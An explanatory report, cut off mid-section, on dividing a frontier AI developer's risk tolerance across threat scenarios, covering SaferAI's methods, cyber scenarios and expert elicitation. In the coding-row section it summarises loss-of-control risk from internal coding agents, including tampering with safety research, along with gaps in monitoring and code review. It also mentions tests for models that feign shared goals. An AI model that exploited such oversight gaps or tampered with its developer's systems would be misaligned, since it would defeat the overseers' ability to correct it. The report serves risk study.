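# Dividing an AI model's acceptable risk across threat scenarios according to its intended capabilities

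## What a risk budget for an AI model is

A risk budget for an AI model is a fixed total of risk that the developer allows itself to create and divides among the different ways the model could cause harm. The total is an amount of harm, measured for example in dollars of expected damage per year. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes the idea as part of a larger scheme for managing the dangers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It suggests dividing the total according to what the developer wants the model to be good at. The paper comes mostly from SaferAI, an organisation that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI.

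A developer planning a model that excels at coding, for example, has to decide how much risk of cyber misuse to accept in exchange for that ability, because a model that can find and repair a flaw in a program can also help an attacker find and exploit it. The developer also has to decide how much risk of other kinds, such as help with biological weapons, to accept from the same model. Under a risk budget, it makes these decisions together, because accepting more cyber risk leaves less room for other risks.

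### The total

Campos and colleagues call the total a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call it a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and list "risk limits" and "tolerability limits" as synonyms.

A tolerance can take two forms. Campos and colleagues prefer the first, which combines a probability with a severity over a period of time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI study, gives the example of a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. The second form is for cases where nobody can quantify the severity. The developer describes a harmful event in words and limits only its probability. Campos and colleagues give the example of a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model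 enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

A risk budget only suits a tolerance that quantifies both the probability and the severity of harm, and Campos and colleagues attach it to tolerances "when defined quantitatively". A developer can add the expected dollar losses from ransomware to those from fraud, but it cannot meaningfully add a 10% chance of a damaged power grid to a 2% chance of a homemade pathogen, because the two events are not equally bad. Harms measured in different units cannot be added directly either. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring cyber risk in economic damage and biological risk in casualties, but they do not supply the exchange rate between money and lives that a single budget covering both would need.

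Developers of frontier models mostly work with capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches them. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that each threshold already contains a risk tolerance that nobody has written down. In its example, two people argue over whether a set of safeguards is good enough for a certain level of capability. One points to a threat that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, since inaction seems at least as risky. They are now disagreeing about how much risk is tolerable, which no test of the model can settle.

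Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions on their own. They advise using risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Unreliable estimates are also a problem for a risk budget, perhaps a greater one, because it needs a separate estimate for every scenario that receives a share.

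### What uses the budget up

The budget divides a model's acceptable risk among threat scenarios, which are step-by-step paths from something the model can do to a specific harm. In a ransomware scenario, for instance, a criminal group uses the model to find a vulnerability in a company's software, breaks in, spreads through the network, encrypts the files and demands payment. The steps matter because a capability alone doesn't determine how much risk a model poses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats capabilities as sources of risk whose effect depends on who the attackers are, whom they target and how the harm comes about. Two models with the same coding score can carry very different risks if one is open to anybody and the other only to vetted customers.

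The size of the risk in a scenario is its expected harm: the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of the harm, summed over the outcomes, usually for one year. For misuse by human attackers, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it as

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

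and add up the results over all the pathways they consider. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year without AI, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victims $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. Now a new model raises the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 6%, and the expected harm rises to $36 million. The model has added $16 million. Anterola and colleagues count this increase over the level without AI. Campos and colleagues do not spell out whether the increase or the whole $36 million should count against the budget. The increase seems the sensible reading, since a developer can hardly answer for crimes that would have happened anyway.

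A certain loss of $10 million every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected harm, but few people would regard them as equally acceptable. This is a reason for a risk budget to limit the probability of very large losses as well as expected harm.

The developer then accounts for safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains with them in place. The budget limits residual risk, which is $4 million if filters and account monitoring prevent three quarters of the added $16 million.

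Nobody can read residual risk off a model directly, so Campos and colleagues use two kinds of measurable sign in its place:

- A key risk indicator (KRI) is a sign of how much risk there is. The usual example is a benchmark score, but a rise in criminals' use of language models would also serve. Each KRI has a threshold that triggers action.
- A key control indicator (KCI) is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get around the model's restrictions. It has a level that the developer must reach once the KRI crosses its threshold.

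In an illustration explicitly labeled as fictional, a developer whose model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, needs a particular level of security against theft of the model to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The real numbers would have to come from experts and detailed risk models.

### The proposal

The framework describes the risk budget in a single paragraph, as an example of how to turn a risk tolerance into working limits. A developer may take on a total amount of risk up to the tolerance, and can divide it among the capabilities it develops, each of which has its own threat scenarios. A developer that concentrates on coding might therefore assign a larger share to cyber misuse. Experts should guide the allocation, considering each capability's expected benefits, the developer's strategic priorities and the model's intended focus.

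Campos and colleagues give no formula for turning these considerations into shares, no example with actual shares, and no rule for cases where the considerations conflict. They can conflict when, for example, a capability has large benefits for the public but matters little to the company's strategy, or the reverse.

It is also unclear whether the total being divided covers one model, one developer or all AI systems. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, and hold that in principle regulators should set it, but their paragraph on the budget describes one developer taking on risk up to that limit. If ten developers each did so, the total risk could reach ten times the tolerance. A developer that releases several models in a year and gives each its own full budget could exceed the tolerance in the same way. A working version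 of the proposal would need a rule for which models share a total.

SaferAI's later work does little to fill these gaps. Stelling and colleagues rate developers' safety policies partly on whether they set a risk tolerance for each area of risk, and they give credit if the same tolerance applies to all areas. That criterion is hard to reconcile with a division that deliberately favours one area, though it may only mean that a developer need not set a different number for each area. None of the criteria on risk tolerance covers how a developer has divided a total.

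Other writers use the term "risk budget" differently. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on the continual monitoring of AI risk, splits an allowable total among parts of a system, such as datasets, hardware and models, while Campos and colleagues split the total by the kind of harm each path leads to.

### What a larger share permits

A risk budget is a quantity of risk, limited by the developer's risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues write that the coding developer might allocate "a larger portion of their risk budget to address potential cyber-misuse risks". This means that the developer tolerates more residual cyber risk and has less of the budget left for other scenarios. The words "budget" and "address" will probably lead some readers to think that the developer should spend more money on cyber defences, but the preceding sentences in the proposal rule this out.

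Dividing the tolerance unequally changes what the safeguards must achieve in each scenario. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tolerance is $100 million of expected harm per year and that there are four scenarios. An equal division allows $25 million for each. The developer of the coding model instead allows $55 million for cyber misuse and $15 million for each of the other three.

| Scenario | Risk before safeguards | Reduction needed with equal shares | Reduction needed with the coding model's shares |
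|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | $250 million | 90% | 78% |
| Automated fraud | $60 million | 58% | 75% |

Compared with an equal division, the cyber safeguards can now be weaker, but the fraud safeguards have to be stronger. If the developer cannot achieve the 75%, it has to hold the model back or reduce the capabilities that help fraudsters, even though fraud has nothing to do with the model's purpose.

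The share of the risk budget given to cyber risk sets how much of that risk the security team may leave in place, not how much money it may spend. A strong coding model starts out with more cyber risk than a weak one, and preventing 78% of $250 million in risk may well cost more than preventing 90% of $30 million. So the developer may need a bigger security team for the strong model as well as a bigger share.

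### Why the division comes before training

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk management in the planning phase, before the final training run, which is the long, expensive computation that produces the finished model. In this phase, developers set both the risk tolerance and the KRI and KCI thresholds. Dividing the tolerance across threat scenarios comes between those two steps, so it also belongs to the planning phase.

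One reason they give is that some safeguards take a long time to build, especially security against model theft. The other is that a developer that leaves the work until release is near will feel commercial pressure to compromise on safety to meet the deadline. In a summary of the framework, SaferAI adds that early risk work need not delay a safe product, because it can run in parallel with capabilities work.

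Another reason to divide the budget before training is that a developer can vary a model's capability most freely while the model is still a plan. For any scenario, setting two of the three quantities (the tolerated risk, the capability and the strength of the safeguards) determines the third. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, which in practice leaves capability as the main thing a developer can vary. A developer that divides the budget after training will be tempted to fit the shares to the model it already has, in which case the budget would not constrain the model.

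To plan ahead, developers can use scaling laws, empirical relations between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance, to predict which KRI thresholds the model will probably cross. Campos and colleagues still insist on measurement during training, because the predictions can fail and new abilities can change a scenario. They mention the growth in the amount of text a model can take in at once, which may allow a model that learned little about dangerous biology in training to help an attacker who gives it the literature. SaferAI also concedes that thresholds should depend on the conditions of deployment and on how many copies of the model run, since both affect the risk, but leaves that refinement for later.

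Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a general tension in managing frontier AI. Existing standards tell organisations to set their objectives early and to keep revising them, but developers may not know enough at the start to do so with confidence. Ziosi and colleagues also warn against planning only for intended uses, since foreseeable misuse can be very different. The early shares of a risk budget therefore have to be provisional, with a rule about who may change them and on what evidence. Without such a rule, revision gives the developer another chance to fit the shares to the finished model.

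Campos and colleagues do not write the procedure out as one list. Put together from the parts of their framework, it runs as follows:

1. The developer decides what the model is for and forecasts its capabilities.
2. It identifies the threat scenarios that these capabilities could feed, including those outside the intended use.
3. It states the risk tolerance, as a probability and a severity per year where possible.
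4. Experts estimate the risk in each scenario.
5. The developer, with expert guidance, divides the tolerance into shares according to expected benefits, strategic priorities and the model's intended focus.
6. It translates each share into KRI thresholds and the KCI levels that go with them.
7. It prepares the safeguards that it expects to need.
8. During training it measures the KRIs, has testers search for unforeseen risks, and revises the scenarios and thresholds if they find any. If it cannot reach a required KCI level, it pauses development until it can.
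9. After release it keeps monitoring both kinds of indicator, along with real incidents, in case the early estimates were too optimistic.

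## Which threats follow from a planned strength such as coding

Once a developer has decided what its model should be good at, it needs to list the ways those strengths could cause harm. Campos and colleagues assume that each capability has its own scenarios, but they do not explain how to get from a list of capabilities to a list of scenarios.

One way to identify these threats is to draw up a table with the planned capabilities as rows and the threat scenarios as columns. Each cell records how strongly the capability contributes to the scenario. The entries below are rough judgements for illustration, and experts would have to replace them with estimates.

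| Capability | Cyberattack | Loss of control of coding agents | Faster AI research | Automated fraud | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | strong | strong | strong | moderate | weak |
| Mathematics | moderate | weak | strong | weak | weak |
| Persuasive writing | moderate | moderate | weak | strong | weak |
| Biology | weak | weak | weak | weak | strong |
| Long unsupervised work | strong | strong | strong | moderate | moderate |

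To fill in a cell, the developer goes through the steps of the scenario and asks what a large improvement in the capability would change. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's general guide to estimating AI risk, splits misuse scenarios into four factors the developer can ask about: how many people attempt the attack, how often each of them attempts it, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Better coding plausibly raises all four for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, it might help with software that analyses genetic sequences, but the laboratory work stays just as hard.

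The table treats capabilities one at a time, but Murray and colleagues point out that a capability can be below the level of concern alone and above it in combination with another. In a phishing attack, for instance, persuasive writing gets the victim to click a link and coding supplies the malware behind it. A developer can add rows for the combinations its model will have.

The columns shouldn't come from the model's intended use, because attackers have no reason to keep to it. Campos and colleagues want developers to start from the risks already described in the literature, and to leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Developers would have to justify and document each omission. A coding model's table therefore keeps its biological-weapons column, even if every cell in it is weak. However, Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations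 do not systematically list misuse scenarios, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

### The coding row

The link from coding to cyberattack is the closest in the table, since much of the skill is the same. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separates two abilities that an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software, and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Exploit writing also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why defenders who used a recent model with strong exploit skills had few false alarms. Leaving exploit writing out of a model for honest programmers would therefore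 make it worse at its intended job.

Coding ability also contributes to a threat that involves no outside attacker. AI developers use their own models as agents that write and run code inside the company with little supervision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) defines loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop AI's changes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report describes a related threat, in which a model could use its access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The report focuses on Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, which the company was using heavily for coding and for generating data.

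Better coding raises this risk because staff hand over more work and wider access to an agent that performs well, and because a more skilled agent could do more damage with that access. Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct a typical developer from public documents, assume that it has monitoring, code review and restrictions on what agents may run, and look for what could still go wrong. A 30-minute monitoring delay is long for an agent that acts in seconds. Human reviewers may not keep up with the volume of new code. They also check changes one by one, so they could miss a gradual loosening of security rules across many changes. Carlucci and colleagues describe these hazards for a generic company and do not claim that any particular developer has them.

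The risk of loss of control is hard to quantify, even where its cell is marked strong. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the step-by-step method used to estimate cyberattack risk fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. There is no accepted breakdown of the path to harm, no catastrophe of this kind has happened, and tests of a model's inclinations are still immature. A risk budget still needs either a figure for this column or a decision to limit the risk another way.

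Faster AI research is the hardest of the three to treat as a scenario. A model that writes good code can write training code, run experiments and produce data for its successors. The harm comes later, if more dangerous models arrive before anyone has built safeguards for them. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption, and faster research looks similar. It might be better to treat it as a factor that makes every other column more urgent than as a harm with its own share of the acceptable risk.

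The column also overlaps with loss of control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists uncontrolled AI research and development as a separate risk. Under that heading it describes tests of whether models only pretend to share their developers' goals, and whether agents pick up unsafe habits as they accumulate memories and tools. Both behaviors could just as well count as loss of control. A developer that includes them in both columns counts the same harm twice against its risk budget.

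### How SaferAI chose nine cyber scenarios

"Cyberattack" is too broad a category for a risk estimate, because it covers both a teenager sending fake invoices and a government stealing military secrets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides cyberattacks by actor, target and attack method, which together largely determine other features, such as the attacker's intent and the strength of the victim's defences.

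Actors are rated on a five-level scale of operational capacity, from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The categories of targets start from official American and British lists of critical sectors, grouped by how attackers would approach them. The categories of methods start from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The study's categories were too narrow, since phishing, for example, is usually just one step in an attack, so cybersecurity experts helped define complete attacks.

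SaferAI's methodology paper puts the number of possible combinations at 560. The cyber team cut them down with four rules:

- Historical prevalence: prefer attacks that have been common in the past.
- Realism: drop implausible combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- Expected uplift: keep only scenarios in which AI should give attackers a non-negligible advantage.
- No duplicates: drop scenarios that closely resemble others.

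Nine scenarios remained.

| Scenario | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Financially attractive or data-rich organisations | Deceptive messages, including fake business emails |
| 2 | OC2 | Same | Buying stolen passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| 3 | OC2 | Same | Phishing and malware that steals login details, to gain access |
| 4 | OC3 | Same | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
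| 5 | OC3 | Small companies of this type | Ransomware, entering through a public-facing application |
| 6 | OC3 | Large companies of this type | Same as scenario 5 |
| 7 | OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Moving from office computers to industrial controls, then sabotage |
| 8 | OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Same as scenario 7 |
| 9 | OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Malware that keeps changing its form, to steal data |

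Scenarios 5 and 6 differ only in the size of the victim, as do 7 and 8. By comparing each pair, the team can see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. The team measures all harm in dollars for simplicity, although an attack on infrastructure can also kill people. It estimates the risk for the nine scenarios in the next step of the procedure.

The rules suit a budget in some respects, since they are easy to repeat and dropping near-duplicates reduces the chance of counting a harm twice. The preference for historically common attacks is more of a problem, because a new capability may matter most where it makes a new kind of attack possible. SaferAI's methodology paper partly corrects for this by adding a criterion for scenarios that were impossible before language models. However, all nine of the final scenarios involve a familiar type of attack with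 a human attacker behind it. The rule on expected uplift also requires guessing what AI will be good at before doing the modelling that is supposed to show it. A developer that bases cyber misuse's share of the budget on these nine scenarios needs to allow for the attacks that the rules removed.

### Whether skills rise together

A risk budget based on the model's intended strengths works best if the developer can raise one capability without raising the others. If training for coding also improves other dangerous skills, it raises the risk in scenarios that were assigned small shares of the budget.

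Scores on ordinary benchmarks tend to rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of publicly available models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A single factor, which amounts to general ability, accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. Most of the rest had to do with mathematics and programming, so a model has some room to specialise in coding, but not a lot.

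Those tests did not measure dangerous skills. Liu and colleagues come closer, reporting a strong correlation between models' general reasoning and their success at attacks in the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Their models, all released by January 2026, still failed at tasks that needed long planning. A few months later, however, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when instructed to and given access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

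Developers' documents fit this pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI finds that the model was far ahead of the trend in writing exploits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed. It was also the first to reach "Critical", a level in OpenAI's safety policy at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step.

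OpenAI's earlier releases are perhaps more informative because they include a specialised model. According to a summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 System Card* (2026), OpenAI developed safeguards against high cyber capability for its coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026. In March it extended them to GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model to have them. An intended focus on coding therefore made little difference to whether a model needed cyber safeguards, and at most meant that it needed them a month earlier.

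The cause of the cyber skill remains uncertain. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts that a research breakthrough or larger-scale initial training was the main reason for the leap. He suspects, without evidence from inside the company, that Anthropic trained the model explicitly on cyber tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. If he is right, the skill was at least partly a choice, and a developer that accepts little cyber risk could leave out that training.

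Progress also seems uneven. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, said that Mythos was no better at biology than the model before it. TheZvi quotes him in *Claude Mythos #3* and concedes that the model did not score higher on every test. On a benchmark of complete cyberattacks in Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and its Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%. That is a large spread among leading general-purpose models, although the benchmark exaggerates the differences by giving no credit for nearly complete attacks.

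For the coding row, this evidence suggests strong spillover into cyberattack and much less certain spillover into biology. SaferAI's own cyber models rely on skills rising together. Murray, Quarks and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people into giving attackers access), so they based those estimates on Cybench and BountyBench, which consist of technical hacking tasks. They assumed that the results would give some indication of other abilities, and they list this as a limitation. A neatly divided budget would require the opposite assumption, that skills rise separately.

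### Mathematics and the cryptographic weaknesses

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of a useful strength adding risk in an unexpected threat scenario. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, during tests of unreleased models, each company had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind these methods, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies withheld the details, restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

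They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Reuters as cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The two assessments are compatible, since a serious weakness can still take attackers years to exploit.

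An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), connects the discoveries to mathematical skill, which the joint statement does not do. It says the models' success with hard mathematical problems had already raised concern that they could break codes. Anthropic had made this connection in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) listed recent AI results in pure mathematics and concluded that the same capabilities also apply to cryptography.

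The July post describes two attacks in detail. The first was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

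The second attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that had been weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The model made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, with almost no human help. Neither result affected any system in use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the full AES remained unbroken. Anthropic notes that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

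A developer filling in the table in early 2025 could reasonably have rated the link between mathematics and cyberattacks as "weak". SaferAI's nine scenarios also omit attacks on the mathematics of cryptography, and the rule on historical prevalence would probably have excluded them. A developer that intended its model to be strong in mathematics and divided its risk budget accordingly would have allocated too little to these attacks.

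Besides doing mathematics, however, the model read the research literature, wrote code to test its ideas and, for HAWK, worked as a team of agents that exchanged messages. It also needed direction from its makers. At first it would not take the AES problem seriously because it considered progress impossible, and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. The skill may have been a by-product of other training, though neither company has published enough about that training to be sure. Turning the skill into an attack required someone who wanted one, and criminals and hostile states want attacks too.

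### Holding back one skill

One way to weaken a dangerous skill while keeping useful ones is unlearning, which alters a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried it on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. The model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 31% in biology and from 44% to 28% in cybersecurity. On a broad test of general knowledge, it fell only from about 58% to 57%.

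Another method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with access to a search engine might recover much of what the filter had removed.

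Targeted training can also change a single behaviour. Liu and colleagues developed a method that cut the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36% without reducing their general capabilities. This result does not show whether training can limit a model's own skill at persuading people without reducing its general capabilities.

These results are strongest for biology. Help with biological weapons depends heavily on specialised facts that programmers rarely need, so the developer of a coding model could filter out those facts with little loss and keep the biological-weapons share of the acceptable risk small.

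Cyberattack differs from biological threats because a coding model's purpose largely determines how much cyber risk there is before safeguards. The fall from 44% to 28% shows that a model can lose facts about hacking, but multiple-choice questions don't test whether it can still work out an attack by reading code. A developer that tried to remove that ability would also remove much of the ability to find and repair flaws, which its customers want. The developer therefore has more freedom over the biological share of the acceptable risk than over the cyber share.

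### Predicting the profile before training

The table must be written before the final training run, so its rows contain forecasts. Scaling laws help most with forecasting general ability. Ruan and colleagues showed that the few factors behind benchmark scores improve fairly smoothly with computing power, and that results from smaller models can help predict how larger ones will perform on more complex tasks. Forecasting one dangerous skill is harder, as illustrated by two attempts to place Mythos Preview on a trend.

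A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's figures for general ability. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, which rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

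Epoch AI measured cyber skill by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same period, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both figures measure progress over time, but a developer that knows how much computing power it will use and what it will train the model to do can presumably predict its own model better than an outsider can. If Beren is right about reinforcement learning, the training plan may be a better guide to cyber skill than a scaling law.

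Still, an error of 7 months matters a great deal when skills improve as quickly as they have on Cybench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, available in February 2025, solved about 20% of the benchmark's tasks, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60% later that year. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of the scale. A developer that had expressed its cyber forecast as a Cybench score could not then have distinguished a model slightly above its limit from one far above it.

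Forecasts also need a history of measurements. Epoch AI could not establish how far Mythos Preview had advanced at discovering flaws in source code, which is half of the attacker's work, because the best models had already mastered every benchmark it found for that skill. Cryptography had the same problem until Anthropic and several universities released a benchmark for it in July 2026, along with the attacks on HAWK and AES. For skills like these, a developer has no trend to extend, so it can enter only a wide range in the table before training.

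## How experts estimate the risk in each scenario

To divide a risk budget, the developer needs a numerical estimate of the expected harm in each scenario, not just a rating such as "strong" for the link between coding and cyberattack. It usually cannot calculate this number from past events because there are few records of people using AI to cause harm.

Even the records of ordinary cybercrime have large gaps. Murray and colleagues, who estimated the risk in SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, point out that criminals publish little and mostly mention their successes. Victims often stay silent to protect their reputation, and they can only report attacks they notice. Nobody knows how many attacks fail, so the success rate is hard to estimate. For the worst threats, such as an engineered pandemic, a developer cannot reasonably wait for cases to accumulate before estimating the risk.

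Experiments can supply part of what is missing. Uplift studies, for example, measure how much better people perform a task when a model helps them. But these studies are expensive, and researchers can't recruit a government's best hackers to attack a real weapons maker. The studies also require an existing model, so they can't provide the estimates a developer needs if it divides its risk budget before training.

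Whoever estimates the risk in each scenario has to ask specialists for their judgement, as the US nuclear regulator does for power plants. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this reliance on experts as partly a way of making up for benchmarks that don't measure what a risk estimate requires. It adds that specialists struggle to give informed answers without any data to start from. Several SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts.

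### Splitting a scenario into four factors

Few people could give a sensible answer to the question of how much damage AI-assisted ransomware will do next year. SaferAI instead asks about each of the four factors in a misuse scenario and multiplies the answers:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Experts estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately because AI might attract new criminals or let existing ones work faster.

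Each factor needs at least two estimates. The baseline assumes that AI gives attackers no meaningful help, and SaferAI takes it mostly from historical data. The other estimate assumes that attackers have a model of a given ability. The increase over the baseline is the uplift.

SaferAI has published its full baseline for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The attackers are groups of about ten criminals with roughly $1 million in resources. They enter through a flaw in a public-facing application, steal the company's data and encrypt its files. The low and high values in the table are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

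| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The chance of success is 6.4%. Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

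The estimate of ten groups comes from a chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware they obtain from its makers. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups target small companies, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. Other plausible assumptions give estimates from one to forty groups.

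The 6.4% is low because an attack has many steps and the group has to succeed at all of them. It has a 60% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of running its malicious code there, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights and a 65% chance of spreading to other machines, and several more steps follow. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have worked. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

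Murray and colleagues then checked whether the result was plausible. By their figures, each group earns $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If every affiliate earned at that rate, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year, not far from one firm's estimate of $813 million for 2024. This comparison supports the ransom figures but doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the damage.

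A cybersecurity expert also reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. Murray and colleagues report that he objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but it suggests that he was not just approving whatever he received.

### The IDEA protocol

To estimate the uplift, SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol, a procedure for collecting expert judgements. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

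1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the material and answers alone. For every factor, the expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's answers and reasons, and talk them through with a facilitator.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again, changing as much or as little as they like.
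4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second set of answers mathematically.

An expert might estimate that a group with a certain AI model would make between 150 and 600 attempts a year, most likely 250, and state 80% confidence in that range. Many procedures instead fix the confidence in advance, such as by asking for a 90% range. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, and letting them state their own confidence is supposed to reduce this error.

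SaferAI ties each question to a benchmark. The expert looks at one task and imagines that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimates, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain type of malware. Murray and colleagues tell experts to consider the model's other likely abilities too. Repeating the question for about five tasks, from easy to hard, produces a curve that links benchmark performance to each factor. A developer that can forecast its model's score can then use the curve to estimate the risk before training.

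IDEA is a modified Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, the experts stay anonymous to each other and fill in questionnaires over several rounds. Between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers, and the organisers usually hope that opinions will converge. Under IDEA, the experts do not have to agree, and they talk directly to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments.

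Another approach, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by how well they answer test questions to which the organisers already know the answers. Experts count for more if their ranges usually contain the true value without being too wide to be useful, and those who do badly may not count at all. SaferAI gives its experts calibration exercises as practice, but weights all the experts equally. Cooke's method would be hard to apply here, because good test questions should resemble the real ones, and nobody knows the true effect of a model that does not exist yet. The organisers could ask about past cyberattacks, but an expert who remembers those well might still be poor at predicting what AI will change.

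### Combining the answers by simulation

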